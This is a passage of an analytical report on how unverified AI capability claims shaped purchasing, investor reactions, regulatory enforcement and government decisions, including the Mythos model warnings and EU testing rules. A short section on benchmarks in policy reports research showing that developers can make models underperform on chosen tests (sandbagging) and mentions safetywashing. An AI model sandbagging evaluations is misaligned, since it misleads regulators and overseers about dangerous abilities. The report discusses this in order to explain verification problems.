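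Kahn cites two less extreme figures. In 2023 the consulting firm Capgemini found that 88% of AI pilots never reached production, and in 2025 S&P Global found that companies had abandoned 42% of their generative AI pilots. Romero (2025) recounts in *Why You Can't Trust Most AI Studies* that ten weeks after the NANDA report, a Wharton survey found that 75% of enterprises already saw a positive return.

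These results can all be true at once. A company that abandons four pilots and profits from the fifth has an 80% failure rate and may still report a positive return. Executives who report a return may want to defend their own decision, and few can know how the business would have done without AI.

In the small sample of NANDA interviews, trust in the vendor was among buyers' most common criteria for choosing a tool. Executives found products mainly through existing suppliers, partners and acquaintances. The more successful buyers judged tools by business results and ignored benchmark scores. One corporate lawyer's organisation had spent $50,000 on a contract analysis tool, but she preferred ChatGPT for drafting. The vendor claimed to use the same underlying technology, and she had no evident way to check this.

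The published interview questions cover how firms choose vendors and whether they have seen a return, but not what the vendors had promised, so a disappointing pilot is weak evidence that a vendor's claims were inflated. Staff rated reluctance to adopt new tools as the biggest obstacle to wider use, followed by doubts about output quality. Only the doubts about quality suggest that the systems performed worse than people expected.

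### Investors

Shares in Nvidia, Microsoft, Alphabet and the data centre company CoreWeave fell significantly in the week when the 95% figure spread, and many reports blamed the NANDA study. But Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had also said there was a bubble in privately held AI start-ups, so no one can tell how much each contributed to the fall. Kahn notes that earlier surveys with similar findings had not affected the market, and he thinks investors were looking for reasons to sell.

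One bad week is poor evidence of how claims affect share prices. A better study would follow many capability claims that outsiders later tested. If the claims had inflated investors' expectations, prices should rise after an announcement and fall back when independent tests gave worse results. If prices did not move, that would suggest investors had already discounted the claim. This method would work better for small companies than for a firm like Microsoft, whose share price depends on many other things.

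### Claims that regulators challenged

Legal cases give firmer evidence that unsupported claims reached buyers and investors. In March 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) announced settlements with two investment advisers over AI washing, or exaggerating their use of AI. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, has acted against a legal service and a seller of AI detection software. The Attorney General of Texas settled with Pieces Technologies, whose product summarises patients' records for hospital staff.

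| Company | Claim | What the regulator alleged or found | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphia | Its AI used clients' data to predict which companies would succeed | It did not have the AI it described | $225,000 penalty |
| Global Predictions | It was the "first regulated AI financial advisor" | The claim was false | $175,000 penalty |
| DoNotPay | Its "robot lawyer" could replace a human one | It had never tested this | $193,000 and a notice to subscribers |
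| Workado | Its detector identified AI-written text with 98% accuracy | About 53% in testing on non-academic text | Evidence for all future claims |
| Pieces Technologies | Severe hallucinations in fewer than 1 in 100,000 cases | The figure was "likely inaccurate" | Accurate disclosure to hospitals |

The cases against the investment advisers were about whether the AI existed at all. According to the SEC (2024), Delphia made its false statements from 2019 to 2023 in official filings, in a press release and on its website. A client who saw only the investment results would have had trouble noticing that the statements were false. Both firms settled without admitting or denying the findings.

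The FTC (2025) alleged that DoNotPay had not tested its service against lawyers or hired any to check its accuracy, so the agency did not have to prove that the service was worse than a lawyer. DoNotPay may no longer advertise that the service performs like a real lawyer unless it has enough evidence. It too settled without admitting or denying the allegations, according to the ABA Journal's *'Robot lawyer' website DoNotPay settles FTC claims it couldn't deliver on promises*.

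Workado's claim failed for a more technical reason. The FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI* (2025) alleges that the company used a model tuned to classify academic writing, whereas its customers mostly submitted marketing text. A high score on academic writing was therefore little evidence of how well the model would classify marketing text.

An FTC official said that Workado's detector "did no better than a coin toss". That is right if the 53% accuracy figure covers both human and AI-written text, as the press release implies. However, the FTC notice gives 53% as the accuracy on AI-written text. A detector that caught 53% of AI-written text and rarely flagged human writing would be much better than a coin toss, though still far less accurate than Workado advertised.

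The Workado order is the most useful of these remedies for later buyers. Within a day of making a claim about a detector, the company must describe its evidence on the product's web page, and it must keep that evidence. Customers can then examine the description as well as the claimed number, and publishing a false number becomes riskier.

In a settlement, the Texas Attorney General required Pieces Technologies to disclose how accurate its products are and to make sure that hospital staff know how far they can rely on them. At least four Texas hospitals had received the software, and the settlement included no payment, according to Manatt's *Texas Attorney General Settles Deceptive Marketing Allegations Against Health Care AI Company*. The company denies wrongdoing and believes its error rate is accurate, according to Healthcare Dive.

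A claim like this one is hard to check even with full access to the product. To be 95% confident that severe errors occur in fewer than 1 in 100,000 summaries, someone would have to check about 300,000 summaries and find none. At five minutes each, that would take 25,000 hours. Pieces had generated enough summaries for such a test, with more than 5.4 million by the time Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* appeared. A hospital that checked 500 summaries and found no severe errors could conclude only that the rate was probably below 0.6%, which is 600 times the advertised limit.

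Five cases can't show how common such claims are, because regulators pursue only a few of the companies they could. The companies in these cases were also fairly small and sold specific products, and none of the cases concerned a benchmark score from a leading model developer.

### The cost of not believing

As in Akerlof's used-car market, buyers who doubt every vendor may turn down systems that would have helped them. FTC official Chris Mufarrige similarly said of Workado that misleading claims make it harder for legitimate providers to reach customers.

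In the NANDA interviews, a head of procurement at a large consumer goods company said some products had impressive demonstrations but "establishing trust is the real challenge". Many procurement managers ignored most pitches from start-ups, and some preferred to wait until an existing supplier added AI. One chief information officer had seen dozens of demonstrations that year and thought one or two of the products were useful.

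These remarks are good evidence that distrust affects purchases, but they are poor evidence of how much benefit is lost as a result, because nobody tested the rejected products and the chief information officer may have been right about most of them. Two thirds of the organisations that investigated custom tools never ran a pilot, but price, data protection or poor fit with existing software could also explain that.

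Companies that distrust vendors can build their own systems, though this may be expensive. In the NANDA sample, about 67% of systems from outside partners reached full use, compared with about 33% of internal ones. The report notes that the two groups of companies may have differed in skill and attitude to risk. Employees can also use AI tools that their employer hasn't bought. Workers at more than 90% of the companies surveyed regularly used personal AI tools for their jobs, while only 40% of the companies had bought a subscription. A company that refuses to buy may therefore miss less of the benefit of AI than it seems to, but it has less control over where its data goes.

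A company that distrusts a system is usually better off piloting it than refusing it. Suppose half of the systems on offer work, and a working one would gain the company $300,000 while a bad one would lose it $100,000. The company would gain $100,000 on average by buying without a test, and nothing by refusing. A $20,000 pilot that reliably exposed the bad systems would raise the average gain to $130,000. On these invented figures, distrust costs the company most when it can't run a pilot, as with a model under restricted release, or when the important errors are too rare for a pilot to find.

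## Evidence on policy: what governments did with unverified claims

A company can often pilot an AI system before relying on it, but a finance ministry that hears a new model could break into banks can't test the claim unless the developer grants access. Nobody can pilot next year's models. Governments have made decisions without such tests. The best evidence that a claim influenced a decision is an official text that cites it. An official's remark in an interview is weaker evidence, because people may explain a decision differently afterward. A decision that merely followed a claim may be unrelated to it.

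### A forecast in a budget speech

On May 20, 2025, Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission (the EU's executive), told the Annual EU Budget Conference that when the EU negotiated its current budget, "we thought AI would only approach human reasoning around 2050". She added, "Now we expect this to happen already next year" (*Speech by President von der Leyen at the Annual EU Budget Conference*, 2025).

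Von der Leyen was arguing for a more flexible budget. The current one commits 90% of its money from the start, and its flexible instruments amount to less than 4%. She also mentioned floods and heatwaves, and said nobody could know where innovation would lead by the end of the next budget. Her argument depends on uncertainty, so it would work about as well if the forecast were wrong. Although the forecast appears in an official text, it probably made little difference to her proposal.

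The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a campaign group, filed a freedom of information request asking what the forecast was based on. The Commission took about three months to answer, according to L'Indipendente's *La Commissione Europea si allinea ufficialmente alla voce delle Big Tech* (2025). In its answer, the Commission cited its departments' professional knowledge, the scientific literature and four people: Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, and Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner at the University of Montreal.

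On November 10, scientists published an open letter asking von der Leyen to retract the statement. They called her sources "marketing statements driven by profit-motive and ideology" in the letter, which peberanek (2025) reproduces in *AI a velká očekávání (4)*. More than 70 AI scientists had signed when RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment* appeared, and more than 200 scientists and scholars had a week after publication. The letter names Amodei, Huang and Altman but omits Bengio, who is not a technology executive with something to sell.

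A Commission spokesperson told RTÉ that the Commission was not predicting human-level AI the following year, but saying that progress was faster than older forecasts had suggested and that plans should stay flexible. This is a fair account of the speech's argument, but it is hard to reconcile with the words "we expect this to happen already next year", unless the speech's word "approach" can describe AI that is still far from human level.

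The disclosure may not show what persuaded the speechwriters. It contained at least one link that the ICCL traced to ChatGPT, according to RTÉ's *ICCL files complaint against European Commission over use of ChatGPT*. The Commission replied that its staff use AI responsibly and with human oversight. If someone used a chatbot to look for supporting sources after the request arrived, the four names are much better evidence of what the Commission was willing to cite than of what it had relied on in May.

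#### Was the forecast right?

The Commission's forecast that AI would approach human reasoning "next year" referred to 2026, and in mathematics it now looks cautious. AI systems settled several famous open problems that autumn, and few people can reason about mathematics at that level. Abilities remain uneven elsewhere, and GPT-6 Astra failed on most of the newly discovered software flaws in OpenAI's test. The Commission never said what would count as approaching human reasoning, so a determined critic could still deny that it has happened. But the letter called the statement "unscientific and inaccurate", and the 2026 results in mathematics make "inaccurate" harder to defend.

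The criticism "unscientific" has held up better. Three of the four people the Commission named run companies that gain when governments expect rapid progress. Later results do not justify that choice of sources, because an official who trusted every optimistic executive would sometimes be right, and more often when progress is fast.

Disinterested sources would not necessarily have done better. The forecasters in Steinhardt's 2021 contest had no product to sell, and they badly underestimated progress in mathematics. The Commission could have asked people with and without a commercial interest, published their reasons and given a range of dates. Outsiders could then have judged the forecast before 2026.

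#### The case for AI gigafactories

The European Commission stated a similar expectation alongside a much larger spending plan. In its *AI Continent Action Plan* (2025), published six weeks before the speech, the Commission expects the next generation of models to bring "a leap in capabilities, towards Artificial General Intelligence", meaning AI that can match people at a wide range of difficult tasks. It also proposes gigafactories, computing centres with more than 100,000 advanced AI processors each, compared with at most 25,000 in the EU's existing AI supercomputers. The Commission wants to mobilise €20 billion for up to five of them.

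The plan cites no source for its sentence about artificial general intelligence, so readers can't tell from the document whether the idea came from a company. The plan also gives reasons for the gigafactories that don't depend on that sentence, such as the computing power that leading models already need and the risk of relying on foreign suppliers. Those reasons alone would still support building gigafactories, though perhaps fewer or smaller ones.

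Shrishak and Birhane (2025), in *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course*, argue that the plan builds executives' speculation into policy. Kris Shrishak works for the ICCL and signed the letter. The quotation from the plan supports their argument, but some of their other examples are weaker. They mention that the Commission paid Amazon Web Services and Microsoft nearly €200 million for cloud computing, but it did so between 2020 and 2024, so executives' 2025 claims can't have been the cause. They also object to an "AI first" policy under which organisations consider AI whenever they make strategic decisions. That policy doesn't require them to use it, although officials may feel pressure to.

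### The reaction to Claude Mythos Preview

On April 7, 2026, the day Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell gathered the heads of large banks at the Treasury. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026) cites unnamed sources who said the two wanted to make sure that the banks knew about the risks from Mythos and similar models and were protecting their systems. Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026) reports that Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, then confirmed on television that Bessent and Powell had discussed the cyber risks with the bankers. This on-the-record account makes the link between Anthropic's claim and the meeting fairly strong.

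The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had early access to the model, according to the law firm Stephenson Harwood, but its results came out only after the announcement. The bankers therefore got their warning before the public could read any independent test, though US officials may have seen private results.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Access to Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| April 7 | The US Treasury and Federal Reserve warned banks | Unclear |
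| After April 7 | AISI published its first test results | Early access |
| April 21 | The head of Germany's central bank called for wider access | Apparently none |
| Before June | The European Central Bank convened euro-area banks | None |
| Late May | Commission officials planned a trip to San Francisco to ask for access | None |
| June 1 | Anthropic was about to admit the EU's cybersecurity agency | Offered, on terms still under negotiation |

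In mid-April, finance ministers and central bankers met in Washington for the spring meetings of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank. Mythos, a model most of them could not use, added "a layer of dread" to their conversations and raised far more questions than answers, according to Bloomberg's *Mythos AI Sparks Fear and Confusion Among Global Finance Elite* (2026).

Joachim Nagel, who heads Germany's central bank, objected to this arrangement. Bloomberg's *Mythos Access Must Be Granted on Level Playing Field, Nagel Says* (2026) reports that he wants all relevant institutions to have access, to avoid distorting competition. A bank that learns about its flaws from Mythos can repair them before a rival that has to wait, so even someone who doubts Anthropic's broader claims has a reason to want access.

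The European Central Bank called in euro-area banks after learning that Mythos had found flaws in financial software widely used there, according to The Next Web. Such flaws are easier to check than claims about a model's general ability, because the software's maker can reproduce and repair them. But because the release was restricted, European security agencies couldn't see the findings and so couldn't work out which of their own systems were at risk, whether or not Anthropic had exaggerated.

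#### How Europe asked for access

European officials spent about eight weeks trying to get access to Anthropic's model. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, Anthropic turned down a meeting with members of the European Parliament and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier responded that the Commission would make sure to receive access, if needed, once the EU's AI Office gained enforcement powers in August. OpenAI meanwhile gave the Commission access to a new model.

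Commission officials were due to meet Anthropic in San Francisco on May 28, according to Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reports that by June 1 Anthropic had told the Commission that ENISA could join Project Glasswing, which would make it the first EU agency with access to Mythos.

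Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* cites a source who said the two sides still had to agree on how to make the access secure. heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos* reports that one open question was how much access Anthropic would have to EU systems when European bodies used the model. To check the company's claims, these bodies therefore had to negotiate how much of their own systems it might see.

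The tests that eventually appeared largely supported the decision to warn banks, but a ministry would have had to wait about two months for a clear public answer. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence on June 11 and concluded that software makers would have to repair flaws much faster if such abilities became widely available. It also explained that early comparisons had been hard to interpret because Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both scored close to the maximum on many of the first benchmarks, so a large difference between them could look small.

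On June 2, President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity. The order came eight weeks after the Mythos announcement and concerns the same ability, but the timing alone doesn't show that Anthropic's claim led to it.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 12, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals, acting on a claim that the public could not properly examine and that Anthropic said it could not either. The company switched off Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone because it could not verify nationality in real time, Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported for Reuters.

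In this case, the government made the claim. Anthropic said that officials had given it "verbal evidence of a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak", according to SiliconANGLE (2026). It called the government's export-control order the result of a misunderstanding. The law firm Greenberg Traurig describes the order as the first known US use of export controls against a particular leading AI model for national security reasons. The firm also notes Anthropic's statement that it had received no detailed written support for the government's position.

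The government did not publish the order, its reasons or its legal basis. The most likely basis, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), is a 2018 law that lets the Commerce Department tell a company by private letter that it needs an export licence. The department has often sent such letters about chips sold to China, but never one this broad. Some observers suspected that the government was singling out Anthropic, which the Department of War had designated a supply chain risk in February. Without the evidence behind the order, outsiders can't tell whether it was a reasonable precaution, a mistake or a punishment.

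Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the controls on June 30, citing his department's evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the two models, according to Fox Business's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Diversion means that a controlled product reaches someone who should not have it. The word "now" may mean that Anthropic had reduced the risk since the original order, or that the department had looked more closely. Whether the original order was justified depends heavily on which explanation is correct.

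### Benchmark scores in policy

Scores can also influence policy when no particular model is in dispute. Estimates of how far Chinese models trail American ones range from 1.4% to 6.8%, depending on the method. Someone who favours export controls on chips could present a small gap as a reason to tighten them or a large one as proof that they work.

Errors in the underlying scores can be as large as the gap between the two countries. In SPAR's comparison, developers' scores averaged 5.0 points higher than independent ones. Using developers' scores for one country and independent scores for the other could by itself create or hide a gap of about the size in dispute. If all the scores come from developers, the excess may largely cancel out, since SPAR found no significant difference between American and Chinese companies.

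Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues point out in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* that benchmarks are meant to inform the EU AI Act's requirements on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity for high-risk systems. Regulators will also need them to decide which general-purpose models have "high-impact capabilities" and therefore count as posing systemic risk, which brings extra duties. In the United States, benchmarks were relevant to the 2023 executive order on AI and to the AI Diffusion Framework, a set of export rules. The Trump administration has since revoked the order and moved to rescind the framework.

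Eriksson and colleagues, who work for the Commission's own research centre, reviewed about 110 publications from 2014 to 2024. They grouped the criticisms of benchmarks under nine headings, including poor documentation of the test data and commercial pressure to reach record scores. One study they cite found that more than 70% of the benchmark datasets in prominent computer vision papers came from other domains. The reviewers chose papers mainly about the limitations of benchmarks, so their review shows what can go wrong but not how often.

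Developers also have a reason to understate abilities that would trigger extra duties. Eriksson and colleagues describe research showing that developers can make models underperform on chosen tests, which is known as sandbagging. A regulator that accepts developers' scores without checking them could therefore see scores that are too low on dangerous abilities, while customers see scores that are too high on useful ones. No public case shows a developer sandbagging to escape the AI Act, though outsiders would find it hard to detect.

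The review also covers "safetywashing". Scores on some safety benchmarks correlate closely with models' general ability, so a company can present a more capable model as a safer one, and an official who reads only the benchmark's name would not notice.

### What governments now require or offer

#### The European Union

The Commission's powers to enforce the AI Act began on August 2, 2026. The systemic risks it oversees include cyber offence, loss of control, harmful manipulation and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, according to Fortune (2026). In April the Commission could only request Anthropic's cooperation, but Regnier's remark implies that it expected to be able to require it from August.

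A voluntary code of practice sets out how developers of general-purpose models can comply with the Act. Developers that sign it agree to have qualified independent evaluators test models that may pose systemic risks, in addition to their own testing. They can skip the independent tests if the model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if they have searched for a suitable evaluator without success. The developer first judges whether either exception applies. The suggested minimum for most evaluations is 20 business days, twice as long as METR had with Mythos 5.1.

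Under the code, the developer sends the full report to the AI Office and publishes a summary only as far as necessary to assess or reduce the risks. The public may therefore learn that an outside evaluation took place without seeing enough of it to check the result.

#### The United States

The Commerce Department has voluntary agreements with major developers to test models before release. Its testing centre, CAISI, focuses on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). The centre began under the Biden administration as a counterpart to the safety institutes in Europe.

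The executive order of June 2 added a second arrangement. It gave federal agencies until August 1 to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026). The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government up to 30 days of confidential access before a wider release, according to Mondaq. The order does not authorise compulsory licensing. It also sets no criteria for choosing the trusted partners who get early access, according to A&O Shearman, and gives no specifics on safety testing, according to Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026).

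Developers may be less free to refuse than "voluntary" implies. DW reports that within a month of the order, the government had forced two Anthropic models offline and asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. Developers that saw this happen to a competitor have good reason to cooperate.

The group Protect Democracy sued to find out what the US AI testing framework contains. In September 2026 the government released 132 pages, nearly all of them redacted. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that the pages show little beyond the names of two officials who took part in the discussions. Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of AI companies, calls the framework a secret system for deciding which models can be released.

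The government has good reasons to keep the test questions secret, since developers could train on them and attackers could learn which abilities it fears most. Those reasons don't apply to the rules for choosing partners, the threshold for coverage or the right to appeal. Deana El-Mallawany, the lawyer leading the case, argues that secrecy about the terms and criteria invites corruption as well as mistakes that openness could prevent.

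#### Britain, and who can publish

AISI has run the same kinds of cyber tests on successive models since 2023, so it could compare Mythos Preview with earlier models. It published its findings, which were the most useful public evidence available to central bankers in countries without access to the model.

| Arrangement | Must developers take part? | Who sees the full results | What the public can read |
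|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | No, but the AI Act behind it is binding | The developer, its evaluators and the AI Office | A summary, where necessary |
| US framework of June 2026 | No | Federal agencies, on confidential terms | Almost nothing so far |
| AISI's tests of Mythos Preview | Anthropic gave access | AISI | AISI's reports |

Legislators are also considering rules for particular uses of AI. The "meaningful review" in Utah's draft bill on clinical systems, for example, would test a product's answers one at a time without requiring the state to accept or disprove any general claim about the model.

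### Acting before the evidence is in

Critics of the Commission argue that officials who repeat unverified claims let companies set the agenda. A company chooses which ability to announce, when, and who may check it. *Ursula von der Leyen urged to retract AI comments on superintelligence* (Combs, 2025) reports a related complaint from groups such as the ICCL that executives promote fear of an international AI race which governments could win by investing. According to L'Indipendente, the open letter adds that repeating unverified claims weakens the ability of Commission staff to judge the vendors they regulate.

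One argument for acting on unverified claims is that proof may arrive too late. If a model can find and exploit flaws in banking software, those flaws need to be fixed before attackers have a similar model. And if a government acts only on published, independent tests, developers can easily prevent it from acting by refusing testers access to their models.

The Mythos case partly supports both sides. The American warning came before public tests, required few resources and proved sound. Banks that strengthened their defences would have benefited even if Anthropic had exaggerated. But Anthropic decided which institutions could examine its claim, and European officials spent weeks asking for access. OpenAI's offer to the Commission shows that rivalry between developers can help regulators get access to models, though access to OpenAI's model couldn't settle any question about Anthropic's.

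The order of June 12 is a much weaker argument for acting quickly. It was based on evidence that Anthropic said it had received only verbally, and it cut off every customer's access for almost three weeks. It also shut out the independent testers who could have examined the alleged weakness. Defenders of the order can answer that a closed model can be switched on again, whereas a successful attack on a hospital or a bank can't be undone.

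How much proof a government should demand depends on what it plans to do. Suppose, with invented figures, that a new model will lead to attacks costing $1 billion if the developer's claim is true and nobody acts. A warning costs $10 million and would prevent a fifth of the damage, or $200 million, so it is worthwhile if the claim has more than a 5% chance of being true. A shutdown costs $400 million and would prevent all the damage, so it is better than doing nothing only if that chance is above 40%.

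At a probability of 30%, doing nothing has an expected cost of $300 million, and an immediate shutdown costs $400 million. The government could instead spend a month on a reliable test and shut the model down only if the claim proved true. If a tenth of the damage happened during that month, the expected cost would be 30% of $500 million ($100 million in damage plus $400 million for the shutdown), or $150 million, and testing first would clearly be the best option. If half of the damage happened in that month, the expected cost would be $270 million, and testing first would be only slightly better than doing nothing.

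By this reasoning, the Treasury was right to warn banks at once, while the Commerce Department needed much better evidence for an order that closed two models. Von der Leyen's forecast could reasonably support a flexible budget, which is useful whatever happens, but it would be a poor basis for building five gigafactories, because a government can't easily get its money back if the forecast is wrong.

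Verification doesn't guarantee action, since the Belfer Center found no documented policy uptake for most adverse findings. But governments can verify claims sooner by arranging access in advance. AISI had already designed its cyber tests when Mythos Preview was announced, and it didn't have to send a delegation to San Francisco to ask for the model.
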